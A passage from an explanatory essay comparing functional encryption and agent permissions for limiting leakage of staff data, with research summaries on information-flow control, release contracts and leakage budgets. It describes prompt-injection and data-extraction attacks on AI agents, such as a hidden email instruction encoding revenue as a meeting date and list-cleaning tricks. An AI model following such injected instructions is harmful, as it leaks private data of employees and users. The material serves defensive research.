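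The case of one staff table is easier, because privacy filters already provide a cumulative limit on noisy answers, and a shared ledger could apply that limit to capability tokens. But the limit would have to cover all of the holder's tasks together. The office agent received its permissions for five tasks, and it could stay within the scope of each one and still combine the health table from HR's task with the names from the mailroom's task.

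## How permissions differ from cryptographic keys

Like a cryptographic key, a permission lets its holder see something that other people can't. Cryptographers have worked out what keys should reveal when one person holds several, as the office agent does with permissions. But a key works without anyone's approval once its holder has it, whereas the company's database can allow or refuse each request an agent makes.

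### Keys that reveal one function of the data

In ordinary public-key encryption, anyone can use a public key to turn data into an unreadable ciphertext, and the matching secret key turns the ciphertext back into all the data. Someone without the secret key can learn only roughly how long the data are. If the company encrypted its staff table this way, an agent that needed one payroll total would have to get the key to all 240 rows.

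Boneh, Sahai and Waters (2012), in *Functional Encryption*, describe a type of encryption in which each key reveals only one function of the data. It consists of four algorithms:

1. Setup creates a public key and a master key. A trusted authority keeps the master key.
2. Key generation takes the master key and a function f, and produces a functional key for f.
3. Encryption takes the public key and data x, and produces a ciphertext.
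4. Decryption takes the functional key for f and a ciphertext of x, and returns f(x).

A functional key for department payroll would return nine totals from the encrypted staff table but none of its rows. The authority can create the key long after the company has encrypted the table, and the same key works on later versions. Similarly, a mail server with a key that returns 1 for spam and 0 for anything else can filter encrypted mail without reading it.

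If the company can list every function in advance, ordinary encryption is enough. An earlier and more technical paper by Boneh, Sahai and Waters, also titled *Functional Encryption*, describes the method. Whoever encrypts the table first calculates every answer, then encrypts each one under its own public key. The functional key for department payroll is then the ordinary secret key that decrypts the payroll answer. The ciphertext grows with the number of functions, so this method is impractical for a long list. More advanced schemes let the authority choose the functions later, but each key still gives its holder only the answer for each version of the table, as a permission to request the same view would.

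### What the security definition promises

Someone with keys for f₁, …, fₖ should learn f₁(x), …, fₖ(x) and nothing else about x. Boneh and colleagues make this precise by comparing two programs, an attacker and a simulator. The attacker has the public key, the functional keys and a ciphertext of x, and outputs some information about x. The simulator has the public key and the answers f₁(x), …, fₖ(x), but no ciphertext. The scheme is secure if, for every efficient attacker, some efficient simulator can output the same information, because anything the attacker learned must then follow from the answers.

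Many papers use a simpler test. The attacker collects functional keys and submits two datasets for which all those keys give the same answers. It receives an encryption of one of the two and has to say which. A scheme passes if no efficient attacker does noticeably better than guessing.

Boneh and colleagues show in their earlier paper that some obviously insecure schemes pass this test. Suppose the only function scrambles the data irreversibly but gives a different result for every dataset. The attacker then can't submit a valid pair, because no two datasets give the same result, so even a scheme that publishes the data unencrypted would pass. The definition with a simulator excludes that scheme, but Boneh and colleagues prove that no scheme can meet their version of it without an idealised assumption, such as treating a hash function as perfectly random.

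Functional encryption guarantees that an agent with five functional keys learns only the combined view (f₁(x), …, f₅(x)). An agent with five ordinary permissions gets the same combined view from a single version of the table. The guarantee therefore rules out leakage beyond the answers, but it doesn't limit how much the answers themselves reveal.

### Pooling keys

Several people might combine their keys to read something none of them could read alone. Boneh and colleagues call this a collusion attack and consider it the main obstacle to building secure schemes. Their example is messages that only people with certain attributes should be able to read.

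A naive scheme has one ordinary key pair for each attribute. To send a message only to men over 30, the sender encrypts it for "male" and then encrypts the result for "over 30". Suppose Alice has the key for "over 30" and Bob has the key for "male". Neither can read the message alone, but together they can remove both layers of encryption, even though neither is known to be a man over 30.

Secure schemes prevent this by giving each person a different random value and mixing it into all of their keys. Decryption works only with keys that share a value, so combining Alice's keys with Bob's produces a meaningless result.

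A scheme is fully collusion resistant if it remains secure however many functional keys the attackers pool. Other schemes guarantee security only up to a fixed number of keys, q. *Dynamic Collusion Bounded Functional Encryption from Identity-Based Encryption* (Garg, Goyal and colleagues) states that such a scheme guarantees nothing if the attackers have more than q keys.

Amit Sahai and Hakan Seyalioglu's 2010 design, which is secure for a single key, shows what can go wrong. The ciphertext contains a scrambled program that takes the description of any function as input and calculates that function on the data. Each bit of the description has two secret codes, one for 0 and one for 1. A functional key unlocks only the codes that match its own function's description.

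Suppose an attacker has keys for the functions described by 0011 and 0101. The attacker then has both codes for the second and third bits, so it can also run 0001 and 0111, even though the authority never issued keys for them. With realistic descriptions, two keys could give access to a huge number of extra functions, possibly including one that returns the whole dataset.

A scheme can support q keys by running q smaller schemes side by side. The authority draws each new key from one of them at random, and the sender encrypts the data under all of them. If the authority issues no more than q keys, the chance that any smaller scheme exceeds its own key limit is very small. But exceeding the limit in just one may be enough to expose all the data, since each scheme encrypts all of it.

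If the company chose a limit of five for its five permissions, the extra key for Pensions would exceed it, and everything the company had already encrypted would lose the guarantee. Garg and colleagues let the sender choose the limit q separately for each ciphertext. The company could then use a higher limit for new ciphertexts without replacing anyone's keys, but the older ones would remain at risk.

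Fully collusion-resistant schemes for general functions also exist. However, in *Dynamic Collusion Functional Encryption and Multi-Authority Attribute-Based Encryption*, Garg, Goyal and Lu (2024) describe these schemes as extremely inefficient and add that a quantum computer could break some of them.

### Three keys that reveal everything

Suppose the data are three numbers, x₁, x₂ and x₃, and the authority issues keys for x₁ + x₂, x₂ + x₃ and x₁ + x₃. A simple scheme can provide these keys by adding a secret random number, called a mask, to each value:

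| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Mask | 11 | 25 | 8 |
| Ciphertext | 13 | 28 | 12 |

The key for x₁ + x₂ is the sum of the first two masks, 36. The holder adds the first two ciphertext values, 13 and 28, and subtracts 36 to get 5. If the masks are random numbers from 0 to 99 and all the arithmetic wraps around at 100, the ciphertext and this key reveal only that sum. Using the same masks for a second dataset would reveal the differences between the two datasets, so practical schemes for sums vary the masks with each encryption.

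The other two keys are 33 and 19, and they return 7 and 6. The three answers add up to 18, which includes each number twice, so x₁ + x₂ + x₃ is 9. Subtracting each answer from 9 gives the data, (2, 3, 4). The same kind of equation solving reveals salaries from payroll totals.

Recovering all three numbers does not count as a breach under the definition, because a simulator that received only 5, 7 and 6 could solve the same equations. Collusion resistance does not prevent the recovery either, even in a scheme that remains secure with a thousand keys. It stops people from combining keys to get answers that they were never meant to have, but these three answers are all permitted.

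Before the authority issues the third key, the holder knows only that x₁ + x₂ is 5 and x₂ + x₃ is 7. If the data are non-negative whole numbers, six sets of values fit these sums, and the third key leaves only one. An authority that reviews each function separately would see three sums that look equally harmless and would have no reason to object to the third.

### How much real functional keys reveal

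In *Illuminating the Dark or how to recover what should not be seen*, Carpov, Fontaine and colleagues (2020) measured leakage from permitted answers in a more realistic setting. They consider a pharmaceutical firm that wants to run a neural network on patients' encrypted health data. A health authority checks the network and issues the firm a functional key, so that the firm sees the network's conclusions but not the patients' data.

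At the time, practical schemes could calculate only sums and products of pairs of values, which is not enough to run a whole neural network. The firm would therefore use functional keys for the network's first layer and run the rest on the readable results. Carpov and colleagues distinguish minimal leakage, which comes from the final conclusion, from operational leakage, which comes from everything the firm sees while reaching it.

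The researchers trained a second neural network to reconstruct the private data from what the firm would see. One test used images of handwritten digits. With one functional key, the intermediate results revealed about as much as the final conclusion did. With ten keys, the reconstructed images showed recognisable features of the writer's style.

Another test used census records of about 50,000 people to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Carpov and colleagues report that an attacker with the results from six to ten keys could tell with very high confidence that a particular person was male. About two-thirds of the people in the records were men, so guessing "male" would often have been right, but the attack became more accurate as the number of keys increased. The results for rare ethnic groups are less reliable because there were few examples.

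These measurements are lower bounds, since a better attack might recover more. Carpov and colleagues did not run any encryption, because the attack used only the results that a secure scheme deliberately reveals. They also found that they could reduce the leakage by doing more of the work on the readable results, which let them classify digits about as accurately with five keys as an earlier design did with ten. At least for these tasks, leakage was more closely related to the number of keys than to the particular functions. In the three-number example, however, the choice of functions matters a great deal, because a third key for x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ would add nothing to the first two.

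*Homomorphic Functional Encryption* (Nuoskala, Abdinasibfar and colleagues, 2026) also considers leakage through functional keys, but its main result concerns the authority that issues them. Anyone who steals the master key can create a key for any function. The paper's system lets the authority derive functional keys while the master key stays encrypted. It also preserves function blindness, meaning the authority does not see which function a key is for. That protects a firm's secret method, but it also prevents the authority from noticing that a third sum would complete the other two.

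### Comparing keys and permissions

Functional keys and permissions can give access to exactly the same views. The main differences concern what happens before and after the holder gets an answer:

| Question | Functional key | Permission |
|---|---|---|
| What stops the holder from seeing more? | The encryption | A reference monitor that checks each request |
| Can the owner count and refuse uses? | No | Yes |
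| Can the owner withdraw it? | Not for ciphertexts the holder has kept | Yes, for future requests |
| What can it reveal? | One fixed function of the data | Sometimes a fixed view, sometimes almost anything |
| Can an answer give access to something else? | Not within the scheme | Yes |

#### Mathematics or a monitor

The database behind a reference monitor can read the staff table, so an intruder who gets around the monitor can read the table too. With functional encryption, the company could store the encrypted table on a server it doesn't trust, and an intruder who copied it would learn little more than its size.

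This protection relies on mathematical problems with no known efficient solution and on software that implements the scheme correctly. It also relies on the authority, which could issue a key for a function that returns the entire table. In the pharmaceutical example, patients have to trust the health authority to approve only acceptable functions and not to help the firm. Functional encryption therefore moves the access decision from the time of each request to the time the authority issues a key.

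The company can divide that decision among several people. In *Decentralized Multi-Client Functional Encryption with Strong Security*, Nguyen, Pointcheval and Schädlich describe schemes in which several parties encrypt their own parts of the data and must all contribute to each functional key. HR could then refuse to help create a key that combined its health data with names from the mailroom. But to decide when to refuse, HR would still need to know which keys the holder already had.

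Permissions can also use cryptography. For example, nobody can remove a caveat from a macaroon without breaking the cryptography behind its signature. But the signature protects only the statement of what the holder may request. The database can still read the data, and it has to check the token and apply its conditions.

#### Counting uses

The holder of a functional key can use it offline, so the authority doesn't know how often it is used or on which ciphertexts. Using the key again on the same ciphertext reveals nothing new, because the answer is always the same. But if the company encrypts a new version of the staff table every month, a payroll key reveals twelve sets of totals a year, and the holder can compare them.

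The lack of a counter also affects which functions the authority can safely allow. Suppose a manager may ask up to ten times whether Keller earns more than some amount. A database can count the questions and refuse the eleventh. With a functional key that accepts any amount, the manager could find Keller's exact salary by trying every amount offline. The authority could issue a separate key for each of ten amounts, but then it would be counting requests, as a reference monitor does.

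A hardware security module, a device that stores a key and uses it to decrypt data without revealing it, can also count and limit decryptions. It then acts as a reference monitor even though it uses a cryptographic key. Conversely, a permission becomes more like a key when it is a signed token that services check offline, because they can't determine how many copies of the token are in use elsewhere.

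#### Taking access back

The company can withdraw a permission by having the database refuse further requests, but it can't be sure of getting a functional key back, because the holder can keep a copy. In *Functional Encryption with Secure Key Leasing*, Kitagawa and Nishimaki (2022) give the example of a researcher who leaves a group but could still use an old key to analyse its encrypted data. The group could re-encrypt its data to exclude the old key, but that key would still work on any saved copies of the earlier ciphertexts.

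The difference matters only for answers the holder has not yet obtained. Withdrawing a permission doesn't erase the answers an agent remembers. Similarly, an agent with a functional key and a saved ciphertext can calculate the answer at any time. The company should therefore treat a functional key as if its holder had already read every answer the key can produce.

Changing keys regularly limits the damage from a leak. *When One Leak Pays Forever* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies committees that jointly hold a decryption key, such as those that keep blockchain transactions secret until their order is settled. To deter members from selling the ability to decrypt T equally valuable future rounds, the penalty has to equal the value of all T rounds. If the ability works for only one round, a penalty equal to that round's value is enough. Similarly, a thief who steals the key for one month's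 staff table can read only that table, while a permanent key would expose every table the thief can copy.

Lin and colleagues also consider devices that decrypt only the current period's data and that the system replaces once a leak is known. Preventing people from extracting the key isn't enough, because they could sell the device itself.

Someone who legitimately holds several monthly keys can compare the answers they give. Some of the schemes that Nguyen and colleagues describe attach a tag, such as a date, to each ciphertext, and combine only ciphertexts with the same tag. This prevents the decryption algorithm from mixing October's data with November's. But an agent that gets totals for both months can still subtract one from the other, which is how Duarte's salary became visible when she turned 30.

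Kitagawa and Nishimaki propose key leasing, which makes the functional key a quantum state. Quantum states can't in general be copied, so the holder can delete the key and prove the deletion with a certificate. In the simplest version, a quantum ciphertext contains the functional key, and every encrypted dataset contains the secret that unlocks this ciphertext. A holder who destroys the ciphertext before receiving a dataset can no longer recover the functional key. A more advanced version lets the holder use the key on datasets first, as long as the holder deletes it before the number of datasets reaches an agreed limit.

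Key leasing would make a functional key more like a permission, but it would require equipment that can store and process quantum states. It also can't erase answers the holder calculated before returning the key.

#### Fixed functions and open-ended tools

An authority has to specify a function exactly before it can create a functional key, so anyone can in principle work out what several keys reveal together. Companies often describe an agent's permissions less precisely. An instruction such as "Help HR with absence statistics" leaves unclear which rows the agent may read. A tool that runs any database query the agent writes has an exact technical description but could return anything in the database.

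This difference depends on how the company writes its permissions. Department payroll is a fixed view whether the agent gets it through a functional key or a database request. A functional key can also be very broad, for example when its function returns all of x. For measuring leakage, the tool that runs any query is equivalent to that key.

Limiting a holder to one function doesn't control how the holder uses the result. Finance wanted Legal's payroll total for the annual budget, but the same total helps an agent calculate Keller's salary. Nguyen and colleagues describe function-hiding schemes, in which a key doesn't reveal to its holder which function it calculates. These schemes protect valuable methods, such as a consultant's formula. They could also make answers harder to combine, though a holder may be able to guess the function from its outputs, especially if the company labels them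 "payroll".

#### Answers that unlock more answers

An agent's permissions can interact in ways that functional keys do not. Suppose the office agent can search the company's files, and one search returns a link that opens a salary spreadsheet for anyone with the link. The agent can now read the spreadsheet, although none of its original permissions covered salaries. A reviewer who listed the agent's permissions at the start of the task would have missed this one.

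Functional encryption has no equivalent within a single scheme. A holder with keys for f₁ and f₂ can use the answer to f₁ to help interpret the answer to f₂, but not to produce a key for f₃. But the guarantee covers only the encrypted data. If f₁(x) contains a password, the holder can use it to enter another system, just as an agent could use the link.

For the five original permissions, this difference hardly matters. The agent needs staff codes from the health table to use the lookup efficiently, but the lookup has always accepted any code, so the company can analyse the five permissions as fixed views. Once the company adds file search, email or a tool that can request new access, it has to consider which further permissions each answer might help the agent get.

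### Differences that come from the holder

An agent remembers earlier answers, draws conclusions from them, can follow a stranger's instructions, and can run as multiple copies. These are characteristics of the holder, though people sometimes mention them as differences between permissions and keys. An agent can also hold functional keys, and an employee who holds them remembers and draws conclusions too.

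The mail server in Boneh and colleagues' example seems safe partly because it has only one key and uses the answer only to block or forward each message. If an agent did the same job with more keys that detected messages from hospitals, lawyers and recruitment firms, it could learn a great deal about the recipient without reading any messages, even though the encryption would work just as well as before.

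Replacing the office agent's permissions with functional keys would therefore not solve prompt injection. A malicious email could instruct the agent to decrypt the health table and send the result to an outsider, or to send the functional key itself. An outsider with the key and a copy of the encrypted table could decrypt it without the agent, and the company could not see or refuse this. With an ordinary permission, the outsider might have to keep sending requests through the agent, which would give the company a chance to detect them at the database.

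Ten copies of an agent with the same functional keys and the same ciphertext learn only what one copy could. But if the copies instead have permission to request noisy totals and don't share a ledger, they can learn more than one copy could, because each may get a separate answer.

### Encryption between agents

In *AgentCrypt*, Karthikeyan, Guo and colleagues (2026) use encryption to control what one agent can pass to another. They argue that ordinary access controls govern whether an agent may retrieve data but not what it does with the data afterwards. Since a language model can always make a mistake, their system, AgentCrypt, has software outside the model decide who can read each result.

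AgentCrypt has three levels. At the first, agents exchange readable data without protection. The second protects individual items that an agent retrieves, and the third also protects the results of calculations.

At the second level, every database cell has a policy specifying who may read it. When an agent requests a cell, a tool encrypts the value before the agent receives it. The tool uses identity-based encryption, in which any text, such as the name of a role, can serve as a public key. If an employee asks for a colleague's salary and the database agent retrieves it by mistake, the employee receives ciphertext but doesn't have the key to decrypt it.

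At the third level, the agent can calculate with protected data, and a separate program called a security wrapper encrypts the agent's output. The wrapper records which cells the agent has used and lets only people who may read all of those cells decrypt the result.

This rule blocks one way of inferring data that a user isn't allowed to see. Suppose Alice may see her own salary and Bob's, but not Charlie's. She asks the agent to return her salary if Charlie earns more than 100,000, and Bob's otherwise. Either answer would be a salary she may see, but it would also tell her whether Charlie earns more than 100,000. Because the calculation used Charlie's salary, the wrapper encrypts the result so that Alice can't read it.

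Karthikeyan and colleagues tested the third level on hundreds of scenarios based on privacy laws. The agents used fully homomorphic encryption to calculate with data that stayed encrypted throughout. Unlike with functional encryption, the result also stays encrypted until someone with the right key decrypts it. Fully homomorphic encryption also doesn't restrict which functions someone can calculate, so the company needs other software to restrict them.

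| Error | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Wrong database | 5.5% |
| Wrong rows or columns | 1.4% |
| Wrong calculation | 4.0% |
| Technical failure | 3.5% |

The agents made the right choices in at least 85% of scenarios, and Karthikeyan and colleagues report that no error caused a privacy leak. This supports their claim that privacy doesn't depend on the model's accuracy, but the result relies on a specific definition of privacy. In some errors, a user asked for a median and received a sum, which the test did not count as a leak because the user was allowed to see the sum. For the staff table, an unexpected payroll total could give someone the last equation needed to calculate a salary.

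The guarantee also depends on correct policies for every sensitive cell and on a wrapper that monitors everything the agent reads and writes. It covers who can read a result but doesn't ensure that the result is correct. When an agent works with readable data, the model may learn far more than it passes on, so the wrapper has to check every possible output.

AgentCrypt's default rule assumes that anyone who may see every input may also see the combination. If a manager has access to both the health table and the staff-code lookup, the rule lets that manager read a combined list of names with health flags. A mailroom employee who can use only the lookup would not be able to read the list.

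The default rule is also too strict for most statistics. Under it, Finance could not read Legal's payroll total unless it could read all six salaries. Karthikeyan and colleagues therefore let approved tools attach a more permissive policy to some results, such as averages. But these policies don't prevent differencing if Finance can read two totals whose groups differ by one person. Karthikeyan and colleagues acknowledge that every decrypted result reveals the function's value, and suggest adding differential privacy where people might infer too much from it.

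## Limiting what leaves an agent that has combined the data

Some tasks require the combination that auditors and exclusion rules try to prevent. Suppose HR asks the office agent to offer a workplace adjustment, such as a better chair, to everyone with a health flag. The agent needs the health table to find the flagged rows and the staff-code lookup to address the messages, so it will have all 30 names. Refusing either view would make the task impossible, and noisy answers would cause the agent to send offers to the wrong people. The company can still limit what the agent passes on.

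### Where information can leave

An agent has several exits besides its final answer:

| Exit | What it could carry in this task | Who might read it |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | A summary that names Keller | Whoever asked |
| Tool argument | Keller's name, in an order for a special chair | The furniture supplier |
| Message to another agent | The list of flagged employees | That agent and its users |
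| Log | The returned rows and the model's reasoning | IT staff |
| Stored memory | A note that Keller has a condition | Anyone whose later session uses the note |

A filter on the final answer misses the other four. It can also miss disguised information. *Position* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on an assistant that drafts Alice's email. Bob sends her a message with a hidden instruction to look up a project's revenue in millions of dollars and use that number as the day of the month for a proposed meeting. The assistant finds that the revenue is $7 million and suggests 7 May. Alice reads the draft, sees nothing confidential and sends it.

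### How labels travel with data

Information-flow control follows data from its source to each exit. It works in three steps:

1. The owner gives each piece of data a label that lists who may read it.
2. When software combines data, it gives the result a label with only the people who appear on every input's label.
3. At each exit, a monitor compares the label with the recipient and blocks anyone who isn't on it.

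In the invented company, the labels might look like this:

| Data | Who may read it |
|---|---|
| Health table | HR |
| Staff-code lookup | HR, Mailroom, Facilities |
| Department payroll | HR, Finance |
| Names with health flags, from the health table and the lookup | HR |

If the agent tries to send the mailroom a list of names with health flags, the monitor blocks it. The monitor checks the list's label, not its contents, so rewording or encoding the list makes no difference as long as the label stays attached.

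Lahjouji and Colaco recommend information-flow control to anyone who can adopt only one advanced safeguard. It is the only type of mechanism in their survey that covers both compositional leakage and inference across a session, though they rate its use in agents as still emerging.

The staff table shows a limit to that coverage. Labels handle the health table and the lookup well because one of the two is already restricted to HR. But they don't prevent differencing, because anyone who may read two payroll totals may also read the difference. Combining labels never adds a restriction that none of the inputs had, so a result that is more sensitive than any of its inputs gets no extra protection.

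### Why everything becomes restricted

In an ordinary program, software can track which variables affect a result. A language model reads everything in its context at once, and any word it writes may depend on any of it. The safe rule is therefore to give each output the combined label of everything the model has read. Over one working day, the office agent's label would shrink:

| What the agent reads | Who may read what it writes next |
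|---|---|
| Nothing yet | Everyone |
| Staff-code lookup | HR, Mailroom, Facilities |
| Health table | HR |
| A note that only the Legal department may read | Nobody |

Once the agent has read the health table, it can't even tell the mailroom where to leave a parcel, a problem computer scientists call label creep.

The company can slow the agent's combining of data by giving each task its own session or by keeping data out of the model's context. For the chair offers, the model could write one template while a script looks up the names and sends the messages. Lahjouji and Colaco describe a similar design, which uses a trusted plan to set in advance where data can go and blocks any other flow.

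Even then, some results have to reach people whom the labels exclude. Keller needs to receive her offer, although only HR may read the list it came from. Finance needs Legal's payroll total, although it may not read the six salaries. Deliberately releasing a result to someone its label excludes is called declassification. When almost everything the agent writes is restricted, the labels do little to distinguish what can be released from what can't, so the safety of the data depends on the rules for declassification.

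### Asking a separate model

The agent is a poor judge of what to release because the person asking can influence it. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with three attacks that use only ordinary requests. In the first, the attacker invites the agent to fill in its part of a shared document, which the agent doesn't recognise as a request for information. In the second, the attacker asks the agent to clean up a list of real and invented records, and the agent reveals the real ones by refusing to delete them. In the third, the attacker makes the request through one channel and collects the information through another.

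These attacks extracted 43.8% to 75.6% of the protected items when a defence told the agent to verify identities and obtain consent before sharing anything. The attacks that the defence was designed to stop extracted 1.9% to 3.0%.

Their own system, FlowSeal, labels records by owner and intercepts every tool call that writes or shares data, whether or not the agent identifies a privacy risk. When a release needs judgement, a separate call to a language model compares the protected records with the proposed output. This call excludes the conversation, so the attacker can't use the conversation to persuade the model.

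| | Without FlowSeal | With FlowSeal |
|---|---|---|
| Items leaked through a shared document | 52.2% | 0.5% |
| Items leaked through list cleaning, on live Gmail and Notion accounts | 34.7% | 0% |
| Harmless tasks completed | 75.9% | 72.4% |

The left-hand column shows agents with earlier defences, and its last figure is for the best of them. Across all the attacks, FlowSeal leaked between 0% and 3.3% of items. These results are strong evidence for moving the check outside the conversation. But Shim and colleagues leave prompt injection out of their threat model, and a language model still makes the final judgement. Its ability to detect a salary that the agent worked out from two totals depends on whether the salary is among the records it receives for comparison.

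### Writing the release into a contract

A company can instead decide in advance what form a release may take. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *MNC*, attach a disclosure contract to every message an agent sends. It specifies:

- the purpose of the message
- the recipient
- the fields it may contain
- how long it remains valid
- where the recipient may forward or log it
- whether anyone may store it in memory

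The application's developers also write a list of possible messages, from a full explanation to a bare confirmation. The software discards those that break the contract or don't give the recipient enough information to do its job, then sends the remaining message with the lowest estimated risk. If the furniture supplier needs only a model number and a desk number, the order includes those but not the reason for the purchase. A monitor checks the contract again whenever someone forwards, logs, stores or retrieves the message. Anything derived from the message can have a narrower contract but not a broader one.

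A stricter version keeps a cumulative budget. A risk estimator scores everything released so far, and each new message uses budget equal to the rise in that score. In another version, if no message fits, a trusted broker does the private calculation and returns only an authorised result.

Xu and colleagues ran 200 scenarios on each of three small language models. They measured how much more accurately the best of five attackers could identify a secret from the agents' internal activity than from the public output alone. In a separate test, they measured how often forbidden reuse of a message succeeded.

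| Method | Tasks completed | Attacker's gain in accuracy | Forbidden reuse that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 37.3% | 32.6 points | 97.6% |
| Rewriting messages only | 32.5% | 6.3 points | 99.9% |
| Reference monitor only | 40.2% | 24.6 points | 0.8% |
| Contract | 56.7% | 3.5 points | 0.4% |
| Contract with cumulative budget | 47.3% | 2.6 points | 0.4% |
| Contract with budget and broker | 37.8% | 1.7 points | 0.3% |

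The contract hides most of the secret and also controls what happens to the message afterwards. Rewriting a message only hides the secret, while a monitor controls reuse but lets the first recipient learn too much. Much of the contract's success in hiding the secret comes from sending short messages in a fixed format, because a version that did only that limited the attacker to the same 3.5 points. The format may also explain why agents with contracts completed more tasks than unprotected ones, since small models can lose track of long messages.

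In 400 further cases, a short confirmation wasn't enough because the recipient needed evidence derived from private data. Unprotected agents completed 86.5% of these tasks but exposed forbidden information in 58.4%. With contracts alone, completion fell to 68.4% and exposure to 4.2%. Adding the budget and the broker raised completion to 80.4% and cut exposure to 1.6%, though the broker had to handle 41.6% of the cases.

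No run exceeded its budget, but the amounts counted against the budget are estimates, so a low total shows only that the estimated risk was low. If the estimator fails to detect that two payroll totals together reveal a salary, it will count almost nothing against the budget for the second one.

### Checking everyone's rights first

Bhatt and colleagues would avoid most of these judgements by keeping restricted data out of the model's context. Before Alice's assistant uses a document to write to Bob, software checks that both Alice and Bob may read it. If Alice copies in Charlie, he must have access too. If Bob lacks access, the assistant asks Alice for explicit consent, or leaves the document out if it sends messages without her review.

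This stops the meeting-date attack however well Bob hides his instruction, because the revenue figure never reaches the model. The check is also deterministic, unlike filters that try to recognise an attack. Bhatt and colleagues report no leak or task-completion rates, so it is unknown how often excluding those documents would keep the agent from completing a task.

The rule blocks the chair offers unless HR approves. Keller may not read the health table, so an assistant writing to her couldn't use that table without HR's approval. Finance's payroll total would again need to be declassified, and the rule doesn't prevent differencing either.

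### A leakage ledger for generated text

Unlike these methods, the leakage ledger in *Answer-Only Disclosure* (Yuan, Du and colleagues, October 2026) measures, as a model writes, how much a released sentence reveals. It is for a small model on a user's device that works with a large model in the cloud. The small model reads a private document, and the cloud model sees only a public view that the user has approved, such as the question.

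A language model writes one token at a time, usually a word or part of a word, and gives every possible next token a probability. The ledger compares two such distributions. One, μ, uses the private document. The other, p, is a public reference that doesn't. The charge for the next token is the divergence between them:

D(μ‖p) = Σ μ(x) ln( μ(x) / p(x) )

The sum covers every possible token x. The natural logarithm gives the result in nats, each worth about 1.44 bits. Some simple cases show how the charge grows:

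| Next token | Probability without the document | Probability with it | Charge in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" rather than "no" | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| "Yes" rather than "no" | 50% | 90% | 0.37 |
| "Yes" rather than "no" | 50% | 100% | 0.69 |
| The right digit out of ten | 10% | 100% | 2.30 |

For every token, the system goes through these steps:

1. The cloud model proposes a token and sends the probabilities of its 64 likeliest candidates.
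2. The device builds the public reference from these probabilities and gives every other token a tiny share.
3. The small model reads the document, and the device raises the probabilities of tokens that the document supports.
4. If the charge would exceed the remaining budget, the device makes a smaller adjustment that fits.
5. The device picks a token at random from the adjusted distribution and deducts the charge.

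When the budget runs out, the device uses only the public reference. If the device picks a different token from the one the cloud proposed, it sends back the answer so far and the cloud continues from there. The cloud therefore receives information about the document only through the answer.

A common way to speed up such systems is to send the small model's drafts to the cloud for checking, which can leak data that the final answer leaves out. Yuan and colleagues tested this by hiding random six-digit codes in documents and asking for them. With the drafting method, no answer contained the code, but rejected drafts carried the whole code to the cloud in 5 of 48 sessions. With the ledger's protocol, the cloud never received a code that wasn't in the answer.

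#### What a budget guarantees

A random six-digit code carries ln 1,000,000 nats, or 13.8, which is also the charge for six certain digits at 2.30 each. Without the document, a guess is right one time in a million. For a reader of the answer to be right with probability g, the total charge must be at least:

g ln( g / 10⁻⁶ ) + (1 − g) ln( (1 − g) / (1 − 10⁻⁶) )

This reaches 4 nats when g is about 0.34, so a budget of 4 caps the chance of guessing the code at 34%. The budgets of separate answers add up, and the protection disappears quickly:

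| Answers with a budget of 4 nats each | Total in nats | Highest chance of guessing the code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 34% |
| 2 | 8 | 63% |
| 3 | 12 | 89% |
| 4 | 16 | No limit |

Yuan and colleagues therefore recommend one ledger per document instead of one per answer. The office agent would need a single ledger for the whole staff table, shared by everyone who counts as part of the same holder.

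Shorter secrets need much smaller budgets. If Keller's salary could be any of 65,536 equally likely amounts, a budget of 4 nats would cap the chance of guessing it at about 42%. Her health flag contains only 0.38 nats of uncertainty, so the same budget wouldn't protect it. Even for the six-digit code, keeping the chance of a correct guess below one in a thousand would require a budget of 0.006 nats.

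The ledger does not count leaks of anything the user approves for the public view. Its guarantee covers the content of messages but not their timing, which could also depend on the document. The guarantee limits leakage only on average, so a single answer can reveal more than the ledger records for it. A privacy filter for noisy answers compares a table with and without one person, whereas the ledger compares an answer with what the model would have written without the document. The ledger therefore covers facts about groups as well as individuals, but it needs a public reference and control over how the model picks each token. Hosted models currently offer only some of the necessary features.

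#### What it costs

Yuan and colleagues tested the ledger on school maths problems, replacing every number in the cloud's copy with a placeholder. The device's model was very small, with half a billion parameters.

| Method | Correct answers | Average charge in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud model alone, without the numbers | 2% | None |
| Small model alone | 41% | None |
| Both models, budget of 16 | 2% | 16 |
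| Both models, budget of 32 | 7% | 32 |
| Both models, budget of 64 | 53% | 59 |
| Both models, no budget | 83% | 72 |
| Cloud writes a program, device runs it | 69% | None |
| Cloud sees the full problem | 92% | No ledger |

A budget of 16 nats is too large to protect a six-digit code, yet it made the combined system less accurate than the small model alone. The step-by-step solutions repeat the private numbers many times, and the device uses up some of the budget whenever the public reference doesn't predict them.

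Questions about documents had lower charges, with a median of 10 nats when there was no budget. On one set of questions, a budget of 16 nats kept nearly all the benefit of combining the models, but that benefit was slight because the small model alone did almost as well.

The program is a strong alternative for arithmetic because the device runs it offline and sends nothing back. That protects the numbers from the cloud provider but not from someone who reads the result, who is usually the concern in the invented company. The ledger's limit also applies to a reader who sees only the answer and the public view. An agent's tool arguments and messages are generated text too, so the company could count them toward the limit in the same way, but Yuan and colleagues did not test this on an agent that uses tools.

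### Charges that someone assigns

A budget is easier to run if the owner sets how much of it each kind of information uses. In *PLANTWIN* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a cloud model plans tasks over private files it never sees. Software on the user's machine replaces each file with a short description from a fixed vocabulary, and deducts from that file's budget when it reveals a new field.

| Field | Charge |
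|---|---|
| Kind of object, such as a document | 0.5 |
| Role, such as a requirements specification | 2.0 |
| Each tag for its contents, such as dates | 1.0 |
| Each tag for its possible uses | 0.5 |
| How recent it is | 0.5 |
| How sensitive it is | 1.0 |
| Each link to another object | 3.0 |

A document with three content tags and two use tags counts as 8 units if the software reveals every field in this table and no links. Once a file reaches its limit, the software reveals nothing more about it.

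Yu and colleagues set each field's charge by how much they thought the field would help someone identify a file, so a charge of 3 doesn't mean that a field reveals three times as much information as a field with a charge of 1. They say that the budget is not a full information-theoretic guarantee. In Yuan and colleagues' ledger, each charge is calculated from two probability distributions, and a proof relates the total to the chance of guessing a secret. Yu and colleagues also bound the chance of identifying a file, but that bound depends on assumptions about how attributes are distributed among files and how the budget limits disclosure.

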